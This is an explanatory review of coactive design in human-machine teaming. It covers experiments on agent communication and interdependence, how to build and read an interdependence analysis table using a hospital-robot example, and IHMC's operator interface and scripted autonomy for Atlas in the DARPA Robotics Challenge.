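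*Explanation in Human-Agent Teamwork* (Harbers, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment by a team that included several members of the coactive design group. Sixteen people each played two games with a capable agent that searched for and delivered blocks on its own. In both games the agent announced what it had seen and what it was doing, and it adjusted its plans when its partner announced something. In one game it also gave its reasons. For example, it would say that it was going to Room B3 to look for an orange block, instead of naming only the room.

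The explanations made almost no difference to speed. Teams took 596 seconds on average with them and 593 without (p = 0.95). People felt they understood what the agent was doing better with explanations, rating their understanding 6.1 out of 7 against 5.1 without. Ten of the 16 people thought the agent gave too little information without explanations, and one thought so with them.

Harbers and colleagues offered several reasons for the lack of an effect on speed. Reading the longer messages may have taken as much time as it saved. Most people could work out the agent's reasons from what it did, and some assumed from the start that it would be cooperative. Some players also mistook yellow for light green, which delayed them badly. The researchers thought explanations might help more if the agent had an odd limitation that its partner had to discover.

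This agent combined high autonomy with a steady supply of information, roughly what the first experiment lacked, and people got on with it fairly well. But both versions informed their partners, so comparing them can't show how much the basic announcements helped. That would require an equally autonomous agent that said nothing.

Harbers and colleagues also asked people to rate the team's performance. They found correlations with the actual results as low as −0.55 and concluded that people judged performance badly, which would weaken the students' verdict on treatment 3. The figure is hard to interpret, though, because they measured performance by completion time, where lower is better. If they correlated the ratings with raw times, a negative value would mean that people had judged rather well.

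### Which information helps

Singh, Sonenberg and Miller (2016), in *Communication and Shared Mental Models for Teams Performing Interdependent Tasks*, varied the interdependence itself, in teams made up entirely of software agents. Without human players, they could run 1,440 games. They compared three kinds of task:

- In sequential tasks, one agent delivered the first three blocks and another the last three.
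- In reciprocal tasks, the agents took turns, each handling its own colours.
- In team tasks, agents could deliver in any order, but some blocks were so heavy that two agents had to lift them together.

In some games the agents shared only what they knew about the world, such as the location of a block, in others only their intentions, such as which room they meant to visit next, and in the rest both. When two agents worked on a sequential task, sharing knowledge of the world helped more than sharing intentions, but in team tasks intentions helped more. In teams of four, where two agents might go after the same block, intentions also became more important in the other tasks.

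Extra messages did not reliably help. In the larger teams, they sometimes made things worse, because several agents would learn where a block was and all go to fetch it. Singh and colleagues noted that a better rule for choosing blocks might prevent this, and that their agents used information in a fairly simple way.

These results partly agree with the second BW4T experiment. In both, locations mattered more when interdependence was low. But Singh and colleagues' scheme counts a progress update such as "I have picked up the red block" as knowledge of the world and "I have delivered it" as an intention, so the increase in progress updates among human players doesn't fit neatly into either category. Software agents also read every message instantly and without fatigue. The study is good evidence that the most useful information depends on the structure of the task, but not that people would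 benefit in the same proportions.

### Varying interdependence with people

Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2022) write in *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style* that nobody had used BW4T to compare teams of people and agents at different levels of interdependence. They made this comparison in an online search and rescue game with a similar layout of rooms, where the team had to collect injured people and animals instead of blocks, in a set order. Each of the 72 participants played with a virtual robot, RescueBot, for up to ten minutes at each of two levels of interdependence.

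At the low level, the person and the robot each had four victims and their own drop zone. At the high level, they shared one zone and a single ordered list of eight victims. RescueBot also lost the ability to carry critically injured adults and to tell boys from girls, so it had to ask for help.

The researchers divided the participants among four versions of RescueBot. The silent version sent messages only when it needed help, the transparent one announced what it was doing and had found, and the explainable one also gave reasons. The adaptive one gave each reason once and dropped the less important messages when time was short. RescueBot otherwise behaved the same way in all four versions, so this experiment comes close to comparing an autonomous machine that keeps its partner informed with one that doesn't, which the first BW4T experiment did not do.

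People trusted and understood all three talkative versions better than the silent one, and they did not report a heavier workload. At the low level of interdependence, they correctly answered 42% to 47% of questions about the talkative robots' activities, compared with 18% for the silent robot. The questions were factual and asked during pauses in the game, so the answers are stronger evidence about opacity than the Delft students' rankings.

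The robot's communication clearly improved awareness, but its effect on the team's results is less certain. Verhagen and colleagues combined speed, accuracy and the number of victims rescued into one score. Teams with the silent robot ranked lowest at both levels of interdependence, but the only significant effect the researchers reported on this score came from interdependence. With only 18 people using each version, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit from communication.

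With higher interdependence, teams scored lower, people trusted the robot less, and their workload rose from 34.5 to 39.4 out of 100. The robot also became less capable, so it is hard to say how much of this came from interdependence itself. Verhagen and colleagues acknowledged that people may have trusted the robot less for that reason. The same problem affects their measure of reliance, the share of victims that a person found but left for RescueBot to rescue. Reliance fell at the high level, which the researchers thought might reflect lower trust. But RescueBot could no longer carry critically injured adults, so people had to rescue them whether or not they trusted it.

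People also answered more questions correctly at the high level, even with the silent robot, whose partners went from 18% to 56% correct. This increase may not mean that people pay more attention to a partner they depend on, because three of the eight questions were different at the high level. Two of the new ones asked which victims RescueBot couldn't carry or identify, and even the silent robot revealed this every time it asked for help.

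People working with any of the talkative robots sent more messages when interdependence was high than when it was low, but people working with the silent robot sent about the same number at both levels. A machine that shares little may also discourage its partner from sharing, so designers who neglect observability in one direction may lose it in the other. Awareness was more strongly linked to performance when interdependence was high. Each extra percentage point on the awareness questions went with 0.27 more points on the team score at the high level, and 0.10 at the low level. Coactive design would predict this, though the better players may simply have been better at both staying aware and doing the task.

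Verhagen and colleagues also cited an earlier BW4T experiment in which people had to perform some actions jointly with agents. Teams did better when the agents shared only their goals than when they also shared what they knew about the world. Experiments with people, as well as with software, therefore provide some evidence for Johnson and colleagues' warning that too much information can be harmful.

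### When help is optional

In *Who is Helping Whom?*, a more recent study, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) counted acts of interdependence directly. They used a game based on *Overcooked*, in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup and serve it. In one kitchen, a barrier separates the cooks, so they have to pass things across a counter. In the other, each cook can reach everything and work alone, but passing onions across the middle is quicker than walking round.

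The researchers recorded an interdependence whenever one player's action created a condition that the other player's later action needed. For example, a cook who puts an onion on the counter lets the other cook pick it up. They called the interdependence constructive if the onion ended up in a finished soup and the players did not just pass it back and forth.

They recruited 36 students, five of them for a pilot, to play with four AI agents from earlier research on cooperating with unfamiliar partners. In the divided kitchen, where cooperation was necessary, teams that scored higher also had more constructive interdependence (r = 0.81). In the other kitchen the relationship was weak (r = 0.19). People there often started to cooperate, for instance by leaving an onion on the counter, but the agents failed to respond 70% to 98% of the time, depending on the agent. The failure rate in the divided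 kitchen was about 40%.

The strong correlation is less informative than it appears. Each soup in a divided kitchen requires a certain number of handovers, so more soups must mean more handovers. The averages fit this almost exactly, at about five points per constructive interdependence whichever agent the students played with.

The weak correlation is more interesting because it concerns soft interdependence, which Johnson and colleagues believed separates great teams from good ones. Teams in this kitchen could score fairly well even when teammates hardly helped each other. Biswas and colleagues concluded that the score is a poor measure of cooperation, and warned that a person may be compensating for an agent that does not adapt. The warning is fair, but someone who cares mainly about how much soup a team makes could conclude instead that optional cooperation added little.

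The kitchen experiment does not settle the question, because the agents responded so badly that the students could rarely benefit. The researchers also paired each agent with a simple program that kept putting onions on the counter for its partner to cook. Two of the four agents never used the onions, and their teams scored nothing. Help that is optional for the team can therefore hurt a player who commits to it and gets no response.

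In a further test, Biswas and colleagues rewarded three of the agents during training for constructive interdependence as well as for soup. The number of useful exchanges rose steadily, but the agents scored about the same as those rewarded only for soup. These runs were preliminary and involved no human players, who might have valued a partner that picked up the onions.

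## How is an interdependence analysis table built and read?

People in the kitchen experiment often left onions on the counter for AI agents that never picked them up. To avoid this kind of failure, a designer has to work out beforehand where one party could help another, then build in both the offer of help and the response to it. Johnson and colleagues proposed the interdependence analysis table for this purpose in 2014, as the main tool in a three-part method.

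The designer first identifies the relationships that could exist between the people and the machine, and what each would require in observability, predictability and directability (how well the parties can see, anticipate and influence one another). She then chooses which relationships to support and builds mechanisms for them, such as a camera view or a stop button. Next she evaluates how each mechanism has changed the rest of the system, and often returns to an earlier step as a result. Once the relationships look acceptable, she tests the system in the usual ways, by measuring its performance and studying its users.

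The table belongs to the first of three parts. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026), a robotics thesis, describes this part as the most complex.

### The columns

The designer starts with an ordinary task analysis, a list of the team's members and what they can do, and some idea of the conditions they will work in.

The left-hand columns hold the task analysis, which breaks a job into tasks and subtasks. Johnson and colleagues leave the level of detail to the designer. The next column lists the capacities that each subtask requires, including what somebody must sense, recognise, decide and do. One subtask may need several capacities, as when loading a rack of blood samples onto a hospital robot requires somebody to see where the rack is, judge whether it is level, and lift it. The designer considers these separately because a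 party may lack only one of them. For example, a nurse with a bad back can't lift the rack but can see that it is tilting.

The remaining columns show the ways the team could do the work. Each alternative has a group of columns, with the performer in the first and the supporting team members in the others. A team of one robot and one nurse has two alternatives, one in which the robot performs and the nurse supports it, and one in which they swap. A column can stand for a particular person, a role such as "operator", or a whole category of machines.

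With an interdependence analysis table, a designer has to consider how a robot could help a nurse read labels, and how the nurse could help if the robot read them. In function allocation, a designer who decides that nurses read labels better than robots just gives the job to the nurse.

### Four colours with two meanings

The designer then colours each cell in the alternatives. The same four colours mean different things in the two kinds of column.

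| Colour | In a performer's column | In a supporting team member's column |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it | Could make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with complete reliability | Could make the work more reliable |
| Orange | Has some of the capacity, but not enough | Must help for the work to succeed |
| Red | Has none of the capacity | Cannot help |

In Johnson and colleagues' examples, a robot in the performer role is green if it can find its way around an office, yellow if it sometimes fails to recognise a coffee mug, orange if an object is heavier than its 50-pound lifting limit, and red if it has no way to open a door. In the supporter role, a person who helps the robot recognise the mug is yellow, and a robot that works out the shortest route for a person is green.

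The colors mean different things in the performer and supporter columns, so green isn't always good and red isn't always bad. Red in a supporter's column is harmless if the performer is green, since the performer can manage alone. If the performer is yellow, red is a warning, because the performer will sometimes fail and the supporter can't help.

This invented table uses the hospital robot to show how to read the pairs. It covers four steps in sending blood samples from a ward to the laboratory.

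| Subtask | Required capacity | Robot performs | Nurse supports | Nurse performs | Robot supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the sample | Match the label to the order | Yellow | Yellow | Green | Green |
| Load the rack | Lift 12 kg | Orange | Orange | Green | Red |
| Choose a route | Know which corridors are open | Green | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| Leave the ward | Turn a door handle | Red | Red | Green | Red |

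Johnson and colleagues give three guidelines for finding relationships in the colours. The first is to look for a member who lacks a capacity that another can supply. The robot can't lift the full rack, but it can if the nurse takes some of the weight, so both cells are orange and the interdependence is hard. The second is to look for a member who is not completely reliable and another who can make up for it, as with the labels. The third is to look for overlapping capacities, which can offer ways to save time. The robot can choose a route by itself, but the nurse might mention that visiting hours are about to start.

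The door fits none of these. The nurse can open it herself, which makes her green as the performer, but she cannot help the robot turn the handle, so she is red as its supporter. The designer can make the nurse responsible for the door, or change the robot or the door.

### How much does the help add?

A yellow performer beside a yellow supporter tells the designer that help would make the work more reliable, but not by how much. She has to find the numbers elsewhere. Suppose the robot identifies 90% of samples correctly, and a nurse who checks its choices catches 80% of its mistakes. The share of correct samples is then

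0.90 + (0.10 × 0.80) = 0.98

Out of 100 samples, the robot gets ten wrong, the nurse catches eight, and two reach the laboratory with the wrong order. At 15 seconds a sample, the nurse spends 25 minutes checking, or about three minutes for each mistake caught.

The designer might do better by having the robot ask only when it is unsure. If it asks about 20 samples, and those include nine of its ten mistakes, the nurse catches about seven. The result falls slightly to 97.2%, but she spends only five minutes. Both versions have the same colours in the table.

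The 80% must also be the share of the robot's own mistakes that the nurse catches. The robot probably fails mostly on smudged or torn labels, which the nurse finds difficult too, so her accuracy on ordinary labels would probably be too high a figure to use. If that accuracy was 99% and the designer used it, the calculated error rate would be only one sample in a thousand. The nurse could also add errors by overruling the robot when it was right. If she did this for 2% of the samples it had identified correctly, the 98% would drop to 96.2%.

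### From colours to requirements

Johnson and colleagues analysed Fong's navigation robot to show how a designer gets from the table's colours to requirements. The robot can avoid obstacles, but it is not completely reliable at telling whether an obstacle is passable. For example, tall grass may register as solid on a range sensor. The table therefore marks the robot yellow for interpreting obstacles, and marks the operator yellow as its supporter because the operator could help.

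Whatever the colours, the designer can choose not to use the operator, and instead accept some needless detours or buy better sensors. The requirements follow only once she decides that the operator will help, and she can find them by tracing that help through the rows of the table.

The operator can't interpret an obstacle she can't see, so the interpretation row depends on the sensing row. The robot's sensor data has to reach her, which creates an observability requirement. Her interpretation then has to change how the robot drives, which creates a directability requirement. Johnson and colleagues treat the predictability requirement, that the robot will ask before continuing, as implied by the other two.

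Fong's yes-or-no dialogue meets all three, because it appears whenever the robot is uncertain, shows a picture of the obstacle, and lets her answer settle what the robot does. If no answer came in time, the robot could sensibly go ahead on its own judgement, because the operator's help was yellow, meaning the robot could usually manage without it. If the help had been orange, the robot would have had to wait or turn back.

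A designer can derive from the table what the dialogue must do, but not how often the robot should use it. Fong's more experienced users grew tired of the questions, and the designer could not have predicted this from the table's colours.

### Choosing mechanisms and checking their effects

A requirement rarely has only one solution. Fong's operator, for example, might have marked areas of grass on a map before the robot set off instead of answering questions one at a time. Johnson and colleagues expect this part of the method to remain more art than science. When several mechanisms would be sufficient, they suggest choosing ones that serve several relationships. For instance, regular progress reports can tell a nurse both how a delivery is going and when it has finished.

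In the third part, the designer considers what else the mechanism has changed. Suppose the hospital buys the robot a better label reader. The robot's cell for identifying samples turns from yellow to green, and the designer removes the nurse's check to save time. The nurse used to notice half-empty tubes while reading the labels, and now nobody does. The original table had no row for this because it happened as part of the label check. The designer has to add one, colour it, and decide who will look for half-empty tubes.

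The colours also depend on what the designer has already built. When the IHMC team analysed how a remotely operated robot could pick up a hose, they coloured the operator as able to see it because they had built a display with video from the robot. Without that display, they would have coloured her red. A cell therefore records what a person can do with the present equipment, and Johnson and colleagues stress that the table must change with the design.

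### Paths through the table

A team can use different alternatives for different subtasks. *Interdependence as a Framework for Common Ground in Joint activity* (2016) includes a table for a robot crossing rough terrain, on which Johnson marked the workable sequences as well as the colours. A reader can trace a path from the top row to the bottom and see who would do each part and who would help.

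Johnson, Vignati and Duran revisited the table in 2018 in *Understanding Human-Autonomy Teaming through Interdependence Analysis*, adding principles for identifying and understanding the interdependence in a human-machine team. The 2014 paper had deferred such principles to later work because it kept the method simple and left out many of its difficulties.

The number of paths gives a rough idea of a team's flexibility. In the invented hospital table, the team has four ways to identify a sample: the robot alone, the robot with the nurse's help, the nurse alone, and the nurse with the robot's help. There are two ways to load the rack, four to choose a route, and one to get through the door, for a total of 4 × 2 × 4 × 1 = 32 paths. If the designer supported only one way to do each subtask, there would be one path, and a single failure anywhere would stop the delivery.

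The number of paths can be misleading, however. All 32 require the nurse to open the door and either help load the rack or load it herself, so none works if she is called to a patient. An automatic door and 8 kg racks, which the robot can lift, would create at least one path that doesn't need her. That might help more than adding ten more ways to choose a route.

A designer should look first for the rows with the fewest options. Johnson and colleagues treat a subtask that only one party can do as critical, and focus on making that party reliable. Where both parties can do a subtask but neither is completely reliable, they often found it useful to support both, so one could try if the other failed.

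### Other kinds of task analysis

The table's subtasks come from hierarchical task analysis, and its column of capacities resembles cognitive task analysis. Goal-directed task analysis, a form of cognitive task analysis, also records what people need to be aware of. Johnson and colleagues added the other team members, their ability to do or support the work, help that is useful but not necessary, and the option of swapping roles.

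A hierarchical task analysis would divide identifying a blood sample into reading the label, finding the order and comparing the two. A cognitive task analysis might find that experienced nurses look at the colour of the tube's cap first, because the wrong colour rules a sample out immediately. The interdependence table would lead the designer to ask whether the robot could check the cap too, and how it would tell the nurse the result.

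She can't discover the trick with the caps from the table, because she has to know which capacities a task needs before she can list them, and experts often leave out the things they do without thinking. The *Human Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* from MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, has designers start by interviewing people who do the work. One part of the interview uses the critical decision method, in which an expert goes back over a difficult incident in detail. Other questions probe the expert's skills, and the guide links these to properties of a good machine partner: questions about the past and future to predictability, questions about the "big picture" to observability, and questions about improvising to directability. The designer then sorts the notes and writes requirements from them.

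The two methods identify much the same properties and would work well together. Interviews can supply the rows of a table, and filling in the table makes the designer consider who else could help with each row, which an expert who usually works alone may never have thought about.

### Do the colours mean the same to everyone?

The boundaries between colours depend on judgement. Suppose two analysts agree that the hospital robot identifies 90% of samples correctly. One colours it yellow because it usually succeeds, which makes the nurse's check optional. The other thinks that no hospital could accept one error in ten, so the robot doesn't have enough of the capacity, and colours it orange, which makes the check compulsory. Yellow also covers robots that fail anywhere from once in ten attempts to once in ten thousand. Analysts could reduce such disagreement by agreeing beforehand on the standard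 the task has to meet, but the 2014 method has no step for this.

Even IHMC researchers have changed what the colours mean. In *Authoring and Operating Humanoid Behaviors On the Fly using Coactive Design Principles*, Calvert, Anderson and colleagues (2023) drew charts for an operator who teaches a humanoid robot new tasks. The charts have columns for the task phase, the operator, and the robot with its interface, and arrows show the dependencies between them. All the cells use the same scale, in which green means that something generally works well and red means that it is missing or never works.

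This layout is good for finding gaps in a system. For example, two cells were red for the step where the operator chose where the robot should stand. The interface didn't show her a preview of the robot in its new position, so she couldn't check whether it would bump into a table, and it had no tool for calculating what the robot could reach from there. But Calvert and colleagues dropped the columns that swap performer and supporter, so their chart records how the parties work together now and is much less useful for finding other ways they could work together. Someone who knew only the 2014 colours would also misread it.

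Subjective judgement is common in this field. In *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us*, Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues (2025) reviewed methods for dividing work between people and machines for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They found that many of the methods developed since 1983 are qualitative and descriptive, and proposed using simulators and language models to improve them. Simulator trials could also improve the interdependence analysis table by replacing a robot's guessed yellow rating with a measured failure rate.

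### What the table leaves out

The table can become large. If every member takes a turn as performer, each capacity needs four coloured cells for a team of two and 25 for a team of five, so a job with 30 capacities would require 120 judgements for the pair and 750 for the larger team. A designer can reduce the number of judgements by leaving out unlikely alternatives, but she might leave out a surprising one that the table would have helped her find.

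The capacities in the table are also fixed. The robot's cell doesn't change when its battery runs low, and the nurse's doesn't change at the end of a night shift. Redrawing the table as the design develops doesn't solve this, because capacities change within a single day's work. The designer can add rows for different conditions, such as "identify the sample at night", but this makes the table longer.

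A third problem is that the designer colours each row separately. The nurse may be able to check labels, help with the rack, open the door and suggest a route, but not for six robots at once. *Requirements for effective function allocation*, a review of how to divide work within human-machine teams, requires that each party be able to perform all its functions together, including teamwork, as well as each one individually. A supporter's column can therefore be full of green and yellow cells even when that person has far too much to do.

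The colours don't account for the effort of coordinating. A supporter's green cell means that help could save time, but it doesn't subtract the time spent asking for the help and giving it. If the nurse takes 20 seconds to tell the robot about a crowded corridor and saves it 15 seconds, the team is worse off, unless her time matters much less than the robot's. *Incorporating a ‘ladder of trust’ into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) reports that a 2019 review of methods for human-machine teams by Roth and colleagues concluded that a good method should identify the trade-offs between the alternatives. The table lists the alternatives well but leaves the designer to work out most of the trade-offs.

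### Trying the table with other people

The closest thing to a test is *Interdependence and trust analysis (ITA)* (2024), by Centeio Jorge, Jonker (who also co-authored the 2014 method) and Tielman. The three researchers extended the table to cover whether each party is willing and permitted, as well as able, to do a subtask, and asked people to fill it in.

Two pairs of researchers in human-machine interaction tested the first version, which was colour-coded, by analysing a person and a machine frying vegetables together. It had 24 cells for every subtask, and the participants found it overwhelming, partly because of the extra questions about willingness and permission. The result therefore doesn't show that the simpler 2014 table would have overwhelmed them too.

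Centeio Jorge and colleagues then replaced the colours with ticks and crosses, and cut the cells to nine per subtask by no longer asking about support separately. If the person and the machine could do a subtask jointly, they assumed that either could support the other. This made the table easier to fill in, but it no longer distinguished help that improves reliability from help that saves time, as the 2014 colours were meant to do.

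Five people tried the new version in an online focus group. Two were firefighters, and three were researchers who study how people and software agents work together. They had 20 minutes to analyse how a firefighter and a robot called Rob could search a burning building that people could not enter.

The roles caused the most trouble. When a firefighter steered the robot, Rob, by remote control, it was unclear whether the two were moving the robot jointly or one was performing and the other supporting. The researchers counted 23 remarks about what the roles meant and 11 about what the subtasks meant. They suggested splitting movement into deciding where to go, which either party can do, and physically moving, which only Rob can do. This would probably have settled the argument, and it shows how much the colours in a table depend on how the analyst divides the work into subtasks.

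The participants also wanted to know how to choose between several workable arrangements. Centeio Jorge and colleagues had prepared a side table of workloads and times for the earlier pairs, but the participants told them that such figures would be very hard to get for real work. For example, it isn't clear how to calculate the workload of chopping ten potatoes. Two participants wanted more possible answers than yes and no, although the researchers had chosen ticks and crosses to make the table easier.

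Four of the five respondents said the table would help with planning, and four said it would help with designing the robot. One called it a good way to start a discussion, and the group agreed on its final table. This is a reasonable defence against the complaint about subjectivity. If the table is meant to show designers that they disagree about what "steering" means, a disagreement is useful. But a small group that has just seen a worked example may also agree because one or two people lead the discussion, as the researchers acknowledged.

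The five participants filled in one table together, so the study did not test whether separate analysts would produce the same table. It reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.65 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), but this measures agreement between two people who sorted the participants' remarks into categories. No published study seems to have compared tables that several analysts made independently for the same job.

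Johnson and colleagues accepted that a creative designer could have invented their mechanisms without coactive design, but argued that the method has the advantage of being repeatable. A designer can repeat the steps, but it is unknown whether they lead different people to similar designs. Comparing the analysts' requirements would test this better than comparing their colours. The analysts who disagreed over yellow and orange would both want the hospital robot to be able to ask the nurse about a label, but they would still disagree about whether it may leave with the sample if she doesn't answer.

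## How did IHMC use the method in the DARPA Robotics Challenge?

IHMC built its entry in the DARPA Robotics Challenge around coactive design. DARPA set up the competition to speed the development of robots for disasters like the one at the Fukushima nuclear plant, where a robot might do simple jobs, such as closing valves, in places too dangerous for people. The competition had three stages over two years, the first in simulation and the others with real robots.

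IHMC used Atlas, a humanoid robot from Boston Dynamics, in all three stages. The simulated Atlas had 28 powered joints, a stereo camera, and a laser range finder, which measures distances by sweeping a beam across the scene. Its remote operator could sense the robot's surroundings only through the interface.

| | Simulation, June 2013 | Trials, December 2013 | Finals, June 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
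| Robot | Simulated Atlas | Real Atlas | Real Atlas |
| Tasks | Three, each attempted five times | Eight, scored separately | Eight in one continuous run, with one run on each of two days |
| Time limit | 30 minutes per attempt | 30 minutes per task | One hour for everything |
| Communication | A delay of at least half a second, and a reward for sending less data | Alternated between a fairly good link and one with a tenth of the capacity and ten times the delay | A very slow link throughout, with full communication in some areas |
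| IHMC's place | First | Second | Second |

DARPA restricted communication, with the stated aim of encouraging autonomous robots. In the simulation, a team's ranking depended on how many tasks it completed, how quickly, and how little data it used. At the tightest limit, a team could send 64 bits a second, or about eight letters of text.

Johnson and colleagues chose to use data for coordination and accept the penalty. IHMC's final report to DARPA, *DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC)* (2017), explains how the team also reduced the data it needed. The operator's computer kept its own 3D model of the robot and its surroundings, and the software on the robot's side sent laser readings only when they changed that model. A command telling a hand where to go took about 64 bits, so the operator could send roughly one a second even at the tightest limit. DARPA wanted the limits to push teams towards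 autonomy, but IHMC reported that its low-data interface allowed it to keep the robot's autonomy minimal.

### Who could do what with the hose

One of the three simulated tasks was to pick up a hose, attach it to a spigot and turn a valve. Johnson and colleagues made an interdependence analysis table for picking up the hose. Four parts of the job show how the team used the analysis.

| Part of the job | Robot | Operator | What the team did |
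|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise the hose | Could not | Could, from the video | Left it to the operator |
| Take steps and keep its balance | Could | Could contribute little | Worked hard on making the walking software reliable |
| Position the hand | Could, but not reliably | Could, but not reliably | Supported both, and let each help the other |
| Check the grasp | Could not | Could, given a good enough view | Built that view |

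The operator couldn't help the robot balance because of the delay. By the time she saw it tipping and her correction arrived, it might already be falling. The team therefore had only one way to keep the robot balanced, with no backup.

The team could have written software to recognise the hose, but left this to a person because Johnson and colleagues judged that the software would never be as reliable as someone looking at the video. They also decided against automatic obstacle avoidance for walking, which would have depended heavily on machine perception. The teams had nine months to prepare for the simulation, and Johnson and colleagues thought these decisions saved a lot of time.

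IHMC did take on a difficult perception problem when it wrote two programs to drive the simulated car automatically. The programs used the cameras to make an overhead map of the road and choose a path. The team ran out of time to integrate them, so its operators drove with the arrow keys on a keyboard.

### The operator's interface

The screen showed two views of the same 3D model. The left view was the robot's own, with live video set into the model. The right view was third-person, and the operator could move it to see the robot and the hose from any angle.

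The operator needed the third-person view to check the grasp, because the robot's hand hides the hose when the robot picks it up from a table. She changed the angle 34 times in an average hose run. Of the commands the team's operators gave through the two views, 87% were through the third-person view.

The robot could not recognise the hose, so the operator had to mark where the hose was. She dragged a virtual hose until it lined up with the real one in the video or laser data. The robot's software then used the virtual hose to work out where to stand and how to get there. Johnson and colleagues called such virtual objects "manipulables".

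The robot's running estimate of its own position gradually drifted. The operator could see the error when a virtual hose slid away from the real one, and could correct it by dragging the virtual hose back. In coactive terms, the virtual hose made the robot's estimate observable and directable. The operators made 34 such corrections over the five hose runs, and Johnson and colleagues thought that any of the errors could easily have caused a failure.

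The arm had six joints, and it was hard for a person to judge which positions the hand could reach. The team therefore gave the operator a virtual arm to drag into place before the real one moved. The software calculated the joint angles that would put the hand there, and coloured the virtual arm green if the hand could reach the position and red if it could not. In a local news story, Studeri's *IHMC's 'Running Man' is second best in robotics competition*, the operator John Carff said that some other teams' software just let them tell the robot to move somewhere. With the virtual arm, his team could preview the path and check for collisions first.

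In the hose task, the operators used the virtual arm for 99% of their arm commands. For the other 1%, they controlled the joints individually, the slow method that the virtual arm was meant to replace. Johnson and colleagues reported that they would have failed three of the five runs without individual joint control. A designer who looked only at how often people used each control might well have removed that option.

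The usage figures show which tools the operators relied on, but not how much those tools helped, because nobody ran the same task with the third-person view or the virtual arm switched off. The claim about the three rescued runs is also the team's own judgement, though it is easier to believe than a general claim would be, since the operators knew when they had run out of other options.

### Three attempts at a script

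The team's attempt to automate grasping the hose best shows how the analysis applied to autonomy. The hose task varied little, so it seemed reasonable to record the commands from one successful grasp and lift as a script that the robot could replay.

The recorded script kept failing because the robot couldn't check its own grasp, and the script ran from beginning to end, so the operator couldn't check it either. The automated grasp reproduced the operator's movements but not the checks she made along the way, which is a small example of the substitution myth.

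In the second version, the script ran one step at a time and displayed each movement before the robot made it. The operator could now see a problem coming, but could only respond by abandoning the script and recording a new one. The operator had to do this too often because the robot did not position its hand reliably.

In the third version, each step appeared on the screen as if the operator had just entered the command herself, and she could alter, repeat or skip it, or go back. The team also recorded the movements relative to the virtual hose, so if she moved the hose, the rest of the script moved with it.

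| Version | Could the operator see the next step? | Could she change it? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full playback | No | No | Too brittle |
| One step at a time | Yes | No | Any failure meant starting again |
| Editable steps | Yes | Yes | The team used it in the competition |

In the competition, the team used about ten scripts in each hose run, or 50 in all. Half of them ran without intervention. In an average run, the operator paused scripts nine times to check them and corrected seven actions. Eight scripts still failed, and the team recovered each time by retrying, making an adjustment or using another method.

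Those recoveries mattered because, if each script has an 84% chance of working and failures are independent, only about one run in six would complete ten scripts without a failure. More reliable scripts would have helped, but the team would have needed a success rate of about 98% per script to complete four runs out of five without any recoveries.

Johnson and colleagues pointed out that the table already showed what might go wrong, because the robot's cell for checking the grasp was red. Yet they still built the first version and discovered the problem through what they called "many frustrating failures", which the table explained well. They presented the episode as an example of evaluating changes, the third part of their method.

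With the third script, the operator could see each step before it happened and change one detail while the robot carried on with the rest. She didn't have to wait until the robot was stuck and then take control. The Robot Report, a trade publication, later described IHMC's approach as a "sliding scale of autonomy" that let the operator take over when the robot seemed stumped. That description is close to the adjustable autonomy that the group had moved away from, and it misses what was different about the third script.

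### First place, with twelve falls

The simulated competition lasted 56 hours. According to Johnson and colleagues, 126 potential competitors had entered and 26 teams had qualified, though IHMC's later report gives the number of teams as 22. Each of the 15 attempts was worth up to four points, for a maximum of 60. DARPA varied details such as object positions and valve stiffness, and didn't reveal them beforehand.

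IHMC came first with 52 points, 13 ahead of the team from Worcester Polytechnic Institute. Its scores on the five attempts at each task were:

| Task | Scores, in order | Total out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Getting into a car, driving it and getting out | 1, 1, 3, 4, 4 | 13 |
| Walking over mud, hills and debris | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 20 |
| Connecting the hose | 4, 4, 4, 3, 4 | 19 |

The robot fell 12 times over the whole competition. It could continue a run after a fall because IHMC had prepared movements for rolling over, crawling and standing up. On one attempt at the walking task, the robot fell on the hills, got up and earned all four points. On the hose task, the team lost its only point in a run where the robot fell and ended up under the table.

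The team did worst on the car task, mostly because of problems before the driving began. The robot sometimes gripped the steering wheel or the car's frame poorly, and at times the car was in reverse or the handbrake was on. The team lost three points on each of the first two attempts because of these problems.

Having alternative methods helped in another driving incident. The car left the road on a sharp turn, and the operator had to reverse to avoid a building. An automatic routine for changing gear failed because the jolt had shifted the robot in its seat, but the operator could see what was wrong and put the car into reverse another way.

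For the walking task, the operator chose a destination and the software planned the footsteps. It coloured each step by risk, based on the slope and the distance from the previous step. The operator could move a single risky footstep or change the whole route, while the robot kept its own balance. She could leave most of the work to the robot on open ground and become more involved on difficult terrain without switching modes.

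IHMC also trained its operators intensively. Anyone on the team could try out to be an operator, but to qualify they had to score full marks on a task repeatedly, and they had to qualify again whenever the software changed. The team built practice courses harder than DARPA's examples. Each operator handled only one attempt in the competition, with a colleague as co-pilot.

### From the simulator to a real robot

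Six months later, the teams had to do eight tasks with real robots in Florida, including climbing a ladder, opening doors, clearing debris, cutting through a wall and turning valves. Johnson discussed the difficulties of moving from simulation to hardware in a field report on the Trials, and the final report to DARPA describes them in detail.

Several differences between the simulator and the real Atlas robot affected the interface on which the coactive design depended. In the simulator, the 3D model on the operator's screen matched the robot exactly. On the real Atlas, the sensors in the arm joints were only roughly calibrated, so the arm on the screen was in a slightly different position from the real one. The operator could still see an arm and preview its movements, but the information was wrong. Such a display can be worse than none, because the operator has no particular reason to doubt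 it.

The team corrected part of the error by attaching a target to the end of the arm, photographing it in many positions and calculating how far each joint was off. It also began displaying the laser points that landed on the robot's body. If those points did not line up with the arm in the model, the operator knew that the model was wrong and by how much. The second remedy is more in the spirit of coactive design because it let the operator see the remaining error.

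When the laser beam caught the edge of an object, it returned a distance somewhere between the object and whatever was behind it. On the operator's screen, a valve seemed to have a solid shadow stretching back to the wall, which made it hard for her to place the robot's hand behind the valve. The team coloured the laser points by distance, which helped her estimate the valve's actual thickness.

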